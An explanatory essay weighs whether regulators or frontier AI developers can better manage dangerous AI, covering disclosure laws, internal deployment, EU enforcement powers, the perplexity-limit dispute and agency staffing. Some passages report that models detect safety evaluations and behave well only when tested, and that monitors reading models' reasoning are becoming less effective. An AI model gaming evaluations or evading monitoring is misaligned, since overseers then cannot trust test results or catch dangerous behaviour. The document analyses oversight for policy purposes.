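# Can government regulators manage dangerous AI better than the companies that build it?

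## What the dispute is about

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable in existence. The handful of companies that train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are known in AI policy as frontier developers. The models are useful for writing software, doing research and much else, but some of the same abilities could do great harm. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of abilities that would be dangerous: helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing disinformation tailored to each reader, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Most people in the debate want these dangers managed but disagree about who should do it.

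Support for regulation can come from AI companies, and opposition from government. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that the US Congress require risk assessments and independent audits of frontier developers, and that the government have authority to block training runs or releases. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on the same day OpenAI's co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may outstrip human intelligence. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The term ordinarily means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Sacks was referring to a related problem, in which large companies can absorb the fixed costs of rules but startups cannot. A company might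 ask for regulation because it fears its own technology, because it expects the rules to hurt its rivals more, or both, and the request alone isn't enough to tell which.

Three public bodies matter here. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models but has no regulatory powers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, also tests models. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

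### Five tasks

"Managing dangerous AI" covers at least five different jobs, and whoever is best at one of them may be poor at another.

The developer has a model before anyone else does, which gives it a large but incomplete advantage in noticing dangers. Anderljung and Korinek (2024) write in *Frontier AI Regulation* that researchers had wide access to OpenAI's GPT-3 for nine months before anyone found that simply asking it to think step by step made it much better at some problems. Other companies notice dangers too. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), Amazon flagged the kind of safeguard bypass (a way of getting a model to do what its protections should block) that led to the US government's action against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

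Somebody has to judge how big the danger is. This requires knowledge of both the model and the world into which the company releases it, such as how hard it is to grow a pathogen or how well a power grid can withstand an attack. Developers plainly know more about the model, while governments may know more about those outside conditions. Axios found that in the June episode, industry and government had no common view of how severe a bypass must be before it should cause alarm.

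Someone must then decide what to do, which is partly a technical question and partly a judgment about how much risk to impose on people for how much benefit. Expertise in machine learning doesn't settle that judgment. Anderljung and Korinek would therefore have companies produce the evidence that a model is safe enough, and have regulators probe that evidence and decide which risks are acceptable.

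Enforcing the decision is a separate problem. A developer can hold back its own model but has no power over a competitor's, which is why Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Koonin (2026) points out in *Regulating AI Development* that a laboratory could move abroad to escape a domestic supervisor, and that no such supervisor has jurisdiction over the many developers elsewhere. This limits national regulation, though it still reaches further than a company's private policy.

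Finally, someone has to learn from failures. A company can study its own accidents immediately, but its competitors and the public can learn from them only if they hear about them. The EU AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents. However, the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report an incident that occurred in May 2026, and suggests that uncertainty about what the requirement covers may be part of the reason.

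People arguing about competence often give evidence on one or two of these tasks and then draw conclusions about all five. For example, a common answer to the charge that politicians don't understand AI is that the US Congress needed no knowledge of steam engines in 1887 to require that railroad fares be "reasonable and just". Jang puts this answer clearly in *We can't regulate AI*. The example is good evidence that legislators can decide and enforce without engineering knowledge. But every passenger could see the fare, so it is weak evidence that legislators can find a dangerous ability that nobody has yet seen a model use.

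### From self-regulation to licensing

"Regulation" also covers a range of arrangements. Self-regulation, at one end, means safety rules that a company or industry writes and enforces for itself, without legal compulsion. Licensing, at the other end, prohibits the sale of a product until a public authority approves it. Several arrangements fall between them and give the state quite different roles.

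| Arrangement | What the developer faces | What the public side needs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | Rules it wrote itself or agreed with other companies | No expertise of its own |
| Disclosure duties | A legal duty to report tests, risks or incidents | People who can make sense of the reports |
| Liability | Lawsuits over harm it causes | Courts that can trace a harm to its cause |
| Outside audit | Independent specialists who check its work against a standard | A way to tell good auditors from bad ones |
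| Supervision | An agency that can investigate, fine and order changes | Investigators, and legal powers for them to use |
| Licensing | A ban on release until an authority approves | The ability to judge a model before the public uses it |

Several approaches have advocates. In 2026, the White House and several leading AI companies released the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which is voluntary. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes it as a path toward a self-regulation standard. Koonin prefers disclosure to pre-release approval. He wants developers to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to share them confidentially with a designated government body. California and New York have already imposed transparency duties on frontier developers. General liability rules exist, but Anderljung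 and Korinek think that holding companies responsible for reckless releases would probably take new legislation. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, wants independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator under White House control. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments require developers to buy oversight from government-licensed private regulators.

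Governments could require a licence to release an AI model or, more strictly, a licence to train one. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues compare the release licence to the approval of new medicines, and the training licence to the special certificate that experimental aircraft need in the United States. They would reserve both for the highest-risk activities, and in 2023 they thought licensing then-current models might burden developers more than the risk justified.

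Real systems mix these arrangements, and the mix changes over time. Anthropic (2026) asks governments to require testing, outside evaluators and continuing disclosure together. American securities law began in 1934 by leaving much of the policing of brokers and exchanges to private bodies. Congress gave the federal regulator much more control over those bodies in 1975, after gaps had appeared in their performance, and the Cato Institute expects that a similar private regulator for AI might also come under more government control. Beier and MacCarthy (2026) complain in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* that American leaders have swung between the extremes of industry-led self-regulation and strict approval of AI before release.

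### The two cases

Sceptics doubt that governments have the knowledge or the incentives to manage AI well. Hetzner (2023), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation*, reported Schmidt's argument that nobody outside the industry understood AI well enough to say what limits were reasonable, and that the main companies should agree among themselves not to race to the bottom. A 2026 essay in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, goes further and argues that no one in government can or should try to work out the rules. Gavoor (2026), in *Governing AI Without Agencies*, whom that essay quotes at length, adds that legislation moves slowly and its technical definitions go out of date. Sceptics also complain that agencies employ more lawyers than engineers, and Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas and the Cato Institute,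 told Axios that the US government had failed from the outset to recruit and keep technical experts. On incentives, Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, argues that governments respond to the next election, organised lobbies and military rivalry, so they may make AI more dangerous if they take charge of it.

The opposing case, for government regulation, starts from externalities, which are harms that fall on people other than those who chose to run the risk. If a developer releases a model early, it collects the revenue; if the model then helps someone to spread a disease, most of the victims will have no stake in the company. Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* argues that without common standards, some firms will cut corners for profit and leave society to bear the harm. In an early and influential statement of this case in 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues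 called self-regulation "an important first step" but thought it unlikely to protect the public well enough without government intervention. Their contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so the view was not confined to the industry's critics. Anderljung and Korinek later argued that a model costing hundreds of millions of dollars to train gives its owner a strong commercial reason to sell it widely, with or without adequate safeguards. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, takes the same side in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) extends the argument to rival countries, each of which drops its safeguards for fear that another will pull ahead.

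Each side concedes a good deal of what the other says. Tabarrok accepts that AI development has "large externalities" and that competition may push it too fast. David Krueger, an AI researcher who wants more regulation, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that companies pay far higher salaries and that the resulting imbalance in talent would take a long time to correct (transcript on openparliament.ca). The remaining disagreement is over whether a government with such weaknesses would improve or worsen the conduct of companies under competitive pressure. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) advises against heavy regulation in the short term, while the government builds the ability to regulate competently in case the need becomes clear.

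### Two gaps that need different remedies

The claim that regulators "don't know enough" combines two separate problems. The information gap is what the developer knows about its models and conduct but the regulator doesn't. The capability gap is what the regulator could not test, understand or act on even if the developer told it everything.

A regulator can lack information about a model or the capability to evaluate it, and the two gaps need different remedies. If a developer hands over every test result for a new model, the information gap closes for that model. The capability gap remains if nobody at the agency can tell whether the tests were hard enough, or if the agency lacks the computers to repeat them. That agency needs staff and computing power. An agency full of excellent researchers may still not know about a model that the developer uses only inside the company. Reporting duties,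 inspections and protection for whistleblowers can help it find out.

Anderljung and Korinek treat disclosure and expertise as separate needs. They call for disclosure, then add that regulators will need substantial expertise to understand what companies disclose. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) gives a sharper example in its comments on a US framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline, so the framework would ensure evaluation before release only if CAISI had the people and tools to finish in time. Disclosure would not help with that problem. Frazier makes a similar point about equipment in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), arguing that only those with access to the necessary chips can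 do the research that holds developers to account.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues warn that an agency without enough expertise is also more likely to be captured, meaning that it falls under the influence of the companies it regulates. Presumably this is because it must take their word for things it cannot check.

Neither term covers a third kind of ignorance, which the developer and the regulator share. Koonin notes that frontier systems do things their own builders do not fully understand. In those cases the developer has nothing to disclose, and its advantage over the regulator is smaller than the sceptics suppose, though its staff are still the people most likely to work out the answer.

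### What a fair comparison requires

The dispute should be judged by comparing real agencies, with their budgets and politics, to real companies, with their investors and rivals. It is too easy to win by comparing an actual government with an imaginary company, or the reverse. Tabarrok made this kind of realistic comparison when a commenter challenged him. He had written that governments neglect harms beyond their borders and their terms of office, and the commenter asked why anyone should then entrust such harms to firms that care about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that firms weigh the future better than governments do, but agreed that firms' incentives are badly misaligned in important ways.

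The same discipline applies to choosing examples. Tabarrok's main warning is the US National Environmental Policy Act, which environmentalists won in the 1970s and which, he argues, now obstructs clean energy. Another commenter on Tabarrok answered that one such failure proves little unless it is more typical, or more like AI, than successes such as the bans on leaded petrol and on the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The objection is sound, but it also applies to the defenders of regulation, since a list of successes is not a fair sample either. They also have to defend rules that a legislature might pass. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, describes writers who favour targeted rules against AI catastrophes in principle and then oppose the actual bills.

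The dispute is about whether company effort and public oversight together produce a better result than the company would have achieved alone. Hardly anyone proposes that regulators take over the companies' safety work, so it is a mistake to ask whether they would do it better. In most arrangements between self-regulation and licensing, and in most versions of licensing, the developer still runs the tests and builds the safeguards, and the regulator adds requirements, checks or penalties. An agency that knows much less than the developer could still improve the outcome if its questions lead the developer to examine its systems more carefully. But it could also do damage. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, who favour regulation, worry that badly designed rules would burden safety research and so worsen the problem they are meant to solve.

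According to Gavoor, companies adopt voluntary rules partly to prevent government intervention, and the threat of intervention recedes when the rules work. If he is right, some of companies' good conduct under self-regulation is due to that threat, so their record so far is an uncertain guide to how they would behave without it.

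## What regulators can and cannot find out

Regulators may lack two kinds of information that developers have, and a rule that reveals one may not reveal the other. A developer may know a fact about its model and withhold it, for instance that the model can find unknown flaws in widely used software. Economists call this hidden information. The regulator may also be unable to see what the developer did, such as how hard its staff tried to provoke dangerous behaviour before release, or whether they followed the company's published procedure. Economists call this hidden action. Nobody knows some other facts, such as which abilities the next model will have.

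A duty to disclose works well for obtaining facts that a company would otherwise withhold. If the law makes a developer hand over its test results and penalizes lying, the agency learns roughly what the company learned. Disclosure reveals much less about a company's conduct. A company that tested carelessly can describe its testing in the same words as one that tested well, so an official can't tell them apart from the descriptions alone. The official needs evidence that the company didn't prepare for the regulator, which might come from computer logs, an inspection or an employee willing to talk. The written description still has some use, because an inspector can compare it with what happened.

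Disclosure rules can't give regulators facts that nobody knows, and there are many such facts about frontier AI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explains that developers mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data, rather than building abilities one by one. He calls this process "less interpretable" than designing something from scratch. When he published a chart that placed OpenAI's models on a single scale, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on it (quoted by the blogger thezvi, 2026, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). According to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always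 behave as intended, and one of the recent failures happened during the institute's own testing.

On some of the questions that matter most, AI companies may not know much more than a well-read outsider. When a developer reports that it found no sign of danger, the model may be safe, or the developer may have lacked good ways to look. This weakens Eric Schmidt's argument that nobody outside the industry understands AI well enough to set limits. But shared ignorance is not an argument for regulators either, because an agency that lacks the relevant facts will sometimes permit or forbid the wrong things.

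### Models that stay inside the company

Regulators have the most trouble getting facts that a company withholds when the model never reaches a customer. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why it can be riskier than a release. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may also have permission to read the company's code, change experimental code and launch training runs, which a company would not let a public chatbot do.

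Outsiders also have much less evidence about internal models than about public ones. Users complain about a public model, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and rivals compare it with their own, whether or not the developer cooperates. None of this happens with an internal model. Two charts that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered in late 2026 give some idea of what outsiders do not normally see. thezvi points out a further gap on OpenAI's chart between GPT-6.2 and the company's next internal model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best point on Anthropic's chart is also a system that the company uses internally and has not released.

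Suppose, then, that an agency suspects a company of running a dangerous model in-house. Agencies normally proceed in a fixed order:

1. Establish that the law applies to the activity.
2. Demand the relevant documents.
3. Judge whether the company has complied.
4. Enforce the law if it has not.

Whether a frontier AI law applies tends to depend on how much computation went into training, what the model can do, and how the company uses the model. The company holds all of those facts. If the agency may demand documents only from companies that the law covers, it cannot demand the documents it needs to establish whether a company is covered.

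Kwon and Casper find the clearest example in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill before the US Congress. The bill would require developers of advanced models to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request, but the department would first have to know which developers to ask. The bill also bars developers that have not complied from deploying their models, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore run a highly capable model internally for years, in breach of its duty to cooperate, and the department would have no way of knowing unless an employee spoke up or the company released the model.

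Outside estimates are a poor substitute for information from the company. AI laws and bills often use a threshold for training computation, commonly 10^26 operations. In December 2026 Anthropic revealed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer operations than that. Faisal notes that outside estimates had been far higher. A law with that threshold would not have covered those models, and an agency that relied on public estimates would have wrongly believed that it did.

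How much this circle matters depends on the company. Every agency already knows that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the companies at the centre of this dispute, train frontier models. The circle is a serious obstacle when a developer has never released anything, or when a well-known developer keeps a model to itself. An official might well need a register to learn which models Anthropic is running this week, for example.

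### What two state laws make developers report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The table compares the California and New York laws as they stood in January 2026, when Kwon and Casper analysed them.

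| Duty or protection | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | None | Large developers file a statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and renew it every two years |
| Safety framework | Published, reviewed yearly, and covering risks from internal use | The same |
| Transparency report | Public, before the release of a new frontier model | The same |
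| Risks from internal use | Confidential summary every quarter | The same |
| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| Incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report within 24 hours | Report within 24 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Anonymous internal channel, and legal protection for staff who handle critical safety risks | No provision |
| Independent check on what developers report | None | None |

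Registration solves part of the jurisdiction problem. New York requires large developers to identify themselves to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, while California officials have to work out which companies their state's law covers. A company that fails to register in New York when required has broken the law, whatever its model can do. But registration doesn't tell officials which models each company runs internally or how capable those models are. The practical advantage is probably modest, since the largest developers are already well known.

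California's whistleblower rules may be more useful than a register of companies, because an employee can reveal what the register leaves out. A large developer must give covered employees an anonymous way to raise concerns and must report back monthly on its investigation. But the rules cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who finds something alarming may not be protected. Even a protected employee has to notice the problem, understand that it matters to a regulator, and accept some risk to their career.

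Both laws deal with internal use more directly than most. A developer must explain in its framework how it assesses catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must review these assessments before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", so for now each company can choose its own threshold, based for example on how long staff have used the model, how many use it, or how much the company relies on its output.

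Each company also decides which changes to a model are big enough to disclose. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a developer assesses in January, then retrains a little every day in February while connecting it to new tools. By March the system may have substantially different abilities, even though no single change met the company's criteria for disclosure. The next quarterly summary should cover these changes. But the laws require only a summary of the risk assessment, not the test data, methods or incident logs behind it, so officials have little to check the company's account against.

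Incident reports give regulators hard facts, but only about failures. Officials learn little from them about the months of ordinary operation that came before. Regulators also depend on companies to file the reports on time, and companies have not always done so.

### What the EU AI Office can demand

The EU has stronger tools. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer of general-purpose models to hand over its documentation and any further information needed to assess compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient, or to investigate serious EU-wide risks. The office can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. The Commission can fine developers that refuse access or supply misleading information, and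 it has held these enforcement powers since August 2026. These powers can expose careless conduct better than a reporting duty can, because officials can check the developer's account against their own tests.

The AI Act also eases the jurisdiction problem by requiring developers to notify the Commission of each general-purpose model within two weeks after it passes 10^25 training operations. Above that threshold, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

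It is less clear how far any of this applies to models that a company keeps to itself. The Act's rules on general-purpose models cover models that a company places on the market. Under one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory passages at its start), this includes a model whose developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. Elsewhere the Act treats supplying a system for the company's "own use" as putting it into service. Kwon and Casper conclude from these provisions that the Act covers most models in serious internal use, though they acknowledge that key boundaries remain untested. Their reading concerns systems in service in the EU, so a model that an American company runs only in its California offices looks like a harder case.

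Regulators also receive less documentation about models that companies use only internally. Under the Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the Act, a developer writes a detailed report on a model's abilities and test results when it places the model on the market. For an internal model, the AI Office mainly sees the company's safety framework, which describes its processes at a high level, and reports of any serious incidents. The office can ask for more, but someone there must first have a reason to ask about that model.

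Legislators have some excuse for leaving these gaps. When an internal model writes code for the next model, it is both doing useful work and taking part in research. A rule broad enough to cover every such use would also burden ordinary experiments, including safety research. Drug regulators accept that kind of burden. Kwon and Casper point out that companies must submit trial protocols and results to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing, long before any sale.

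### Why a good test result is hard to interpret

Even an agency with full access to a model has to interpret its test results, which has become harder because models increasingly recognise evaluations. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. A model that notices a test may give the answers evaluators expect instead of behaving as it would in daily use. Companies and regulators then get a less reliable picture of the risks.

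A well-behaved model could suspect it is being tested and still behave as usual. But a badly behaved model that hides its tendencies would produce the same result.

A pass is much less reassuring if a dangerous model can usually tell when it is being tested. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agency thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency. A safe model always passes the agency's test, and a dangerous one fails it 80% of the time if it mistakes the test for real work. A pass then lowers the agency's estimate of danger from 20% to about 5%. Now suppose that a dangerous model recognises the test 95% of the time and then behaves perfectly. It will pass 96% of the time, and a pass will lower the estimate only to about 19%. A failure would still show that the model is dangerous.

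Models can also recognise developers' own tests, which in one respect narrows developers' lead over regulators. But developers have other evidence. OpenAI monitors its models during training and while its staff use them, and runs automated auditing agents that look for misbehaviour. A regulator sees none of this evidence unless the company shares it. As tests become less informative, more of the useful evidence comes from watching models at work, so an agency that relies on testing models from outside falls further behind developers.

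According to AIAIAI.FYI, inconsistent data or unrealistic responses from software tools can reveal to an AI system that it is being tested, so evaluators need to imitate real conditions closely. The developer has an advantage here too, because it has records of real use.

Developers typically have one frontier AI model monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. The AI Security Institute found in its pre-release testing that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

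### The dispute over perplexity

Regulators' job would be easier if a single number measured how capable a model is. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed perplexity as a shared measure for all developers.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If p is the probability it gave the token that did come next, the loss is the average of −ln p over a long text, and perplexity is e raised to the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, and a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing blindly among ten equally likely tokens each time. Evaluators use text that the model did not see in training. OpenAI uses a collection of its own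 internal source code and reports the loss, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026).

Pachocki argued that these systems' intelligence comes from prediction, so progress in prediction is what should be tracked. He suggested that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the measure on 30 November, calling it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

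Measuring perplexity has two attractions for a regulator. A researcher at the evaluation group METR, speaking personally and quoted by thezvi, preferred it to computation alone as a measure, because much of the recent acceleration in AI seems to come from using computation more efficiently. Perplexity is also measured on the raw model, before the training that teaches it to act as an assistant, so there is presumably less risk that the model recognizes it is being tested.

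Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but objected to basing a limit on it. His main objection was that loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and this can make the model much more capable while hardly changing the loss. He illustrated this with OpenAI's published losses and Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of overall capability. The figures below are as Faisal reports them.

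| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit on loss alone could have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

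*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, summarises two further objections from Kaplan. A developer could evade a limit with almost no effort by adjusting its training so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. A limit on pretraining would also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, the stage he thinks more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

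Kaplan is right on the narrow point, and OpenAI's chart supports him. thezvi observes that the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the newer model was far more capable. Perplexity can still be useful even if it misses a lot. Ivanov tested the objection in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with equal perplexity, capability scores rose about half as fast (plausibly 35% to 75% as fast) as at the frontier of open-weight models. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could slow progress by up to about half but could not stop it.

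The two companies also disagree less than the exchange suggests. Pachocki never proposed loss as the only measure, and Kaplan would track it alongside a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. They differ mostly over how much weight to give loss.

But an agency could not simply adopt the number. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. Nobody outside OpenAI can recompute its figures without its private code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. To enforce a limit, an agency would need a common body of text that no developer had trained on, and access to raw models,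 which companies rarely release. Kaplan suggests placing outside auditors in the companies to verify the measurements.

### How much does a regulator have to understand?

Some writers conclude that what regulators mainly lack is understanding, which no disclosure rule can supply. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues this by comparing six forms of AI oversight, ordered by how far the AI's abilities exceed its overseers'. At the low end is COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It predicts little better than untrained volunteers do, and it is opaque only because its owner treats the method as a trade secret. Anyone with statistical training could assess it if the owner had to disclose the method. At the high end are frontier models that detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour. Rost argues that even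 full access to their weights and training logs doesn't solve the problem. The difficulty grows when AI becomes part of the oversight process, as when one model monitors another.

Rost acknowledges that six cases can prove little. One person assigned all the ratings. The most capable systems in the sample also come under some of its weakest institutions, especially the companies' voluntary commitments, so the comparison can't show whether oversight fails there because the models are too capable or because the rules are too weak. Rost says that finding a highly capable system whose opacity was ordinary secrecy, which disclosure could cure, would count against the theory.

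The events of late 2026 are at least a partial example. OpenAI's loss figures were a trade secret until Pachocki published them. Within eight days, thezvi had used them to argue that most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came after pretraining, and Ivanov had tested the main objection to the proposal on other models. The computation behind Claude was also a trade secret, and so is the list of models that a company runs internally. Much of what regulators don't know about frontier AI today is secret in the same way, and better disclosure rules would give them that information. Rost's argument is strongest on a narrower question, whether a model that behaves well under observation would also behave well without it. No document can settle that, because the developer doesn't know either.

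The usual reply is that a regulator only has to understand a model well enough to question the developer's evidence, not as well as the developer does. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, presents SB 53 as a law built on this idea. Companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the claims. Finding a weak point in an argument is generally easier than building the argument. An official who couldn't train a frontier model can still ask whether the company tested the unrestricted version its staff use, or how it ruled out the possibility that the model recognised it was being tested.

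The reply is sound as far as it goes, but the arrangement currently provides little checking. Kwon and Casper found nothing in SB 53 or the RAISE Act that would let officials establish whether a company's summaries match what happens inside it. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The perplexity dispute also suggests that the standard of "enough knowledge" is hard to meet. An official who had read only Pachocki's post might have written a limit that stopped GPT-4.5 and missed o3. To see the flaw, the official would have needed a good grasp of reinforcement learning or a rival company willing to explain it in public.

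Regulators will sometimes ask good questions that nobody can answer. It then matters whether they have any power to act on an unsatisfactory answer. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to convince the state that its model is safe before releasing it.

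## Staff, money and computing power on each side

The capability gap, a regulator's shortage of skilled people and computers, is easier to measure than the information gap, because governments publish budgets and job advertisements.

CAISI is the smallest of the three public bodies, with about $15 million for 2026. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, Congress appropriated $10 million of that, and the other $5 million is half of a loan from a federal technology fund. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The EU AI Office began with €46.5 million, less than half of UK AISI's initial £100 million, according to figures in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

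| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About $15 million for 2026 | A little under $90 million, going by Transformer's ratio | €46.5 million at its start |
| All staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | About 250 in August 2025 | More than 140 in 2026 |
| Technical staff | A small expert group | About 90 in August 2025 | Most of the safety unit's 40 or so, and some people elsewhere |
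| Pay | Up to $195,200 on the ordinary federal scale | Above usual civil service rates | About $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025 |
| Access to models | With the developer's consent | With the developer's consent | A legal right since August 2026 |

The United States has most of the leading developers but spends the least on testing their models. IFP calculates that CAISI, the US testing body, would have $850 million a year if it received the same share of government spending as its UK counterpart. Current proposals in Washington are much smaller. The White House has requested $27 million for 2027, a House bill would provide $20 million, and a draft bill that its sponsors have not introduced would authorise $100 million. IFP thinks CAISI needs about $26 million to run basic tests and $84 million to do everything the Trump administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it, so the White House request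 would roughly cover the basic tests.

### Counting the EU's staff

News reports give different sizes for the EU's team, mainly because they count different groups of people. The AI safety unit, which evaluates the most advanced models, had 36 people in late July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had earlier told the European Parliament that the unit had over 40, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work* (Pisonero Hernández). The New York Times reported about 40 in September, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Normal staff turnover could explain differences this small.

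A separate unit handles regulation and compliance. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units together employ 71 people, which leaves 30 to 35 for compliance. About half of the office's more than 140 staff do other work. The European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024) mentions, for example, units for robotics, innovation policy and "AI for Societal Good".

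*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) gives a widely read figure that doesn't fit the others. It reported that the office was expanding by "an additional 38 people" as enforcement began. That is close to the size of the existing safety unit, and also to the 40 or so jobs that the Commission was then advertising for 2027. One of those two groups was probably mistaken for new arrivals as the figure passed from the Commission to the newspaper. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* describes a separate plan, from November 2025, for 53 extra staff. They were also to manage a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies try out AI systems, so not all 53 should be counted as examining frontier models.

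The EU's enforcement staff has grown. In December 2024 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted only about 30 people working on the AI Act. If the Commission fills every post it plans for 2027, the two enforcement units will have about 110. Those new posts depend on the 2027 budget, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). Voss wanted more than 200 people by the end of 2025. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026).

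### What it costs to work like an OpenAI researcher

Developers pay far more than any of these bodies. Transformer reports that technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn seven-figure packages, and that some are worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who earns $1 million a year at a developer makes as much as five people at the top of CAISI's ordinary pay scale, or eight at the top of the range the EU AI Office advertised in 2025. EU staff pay little tax, which narrows the difference slightly, and CAISI can use special hiring authorities to pay senior researchers above the ordinary limit.

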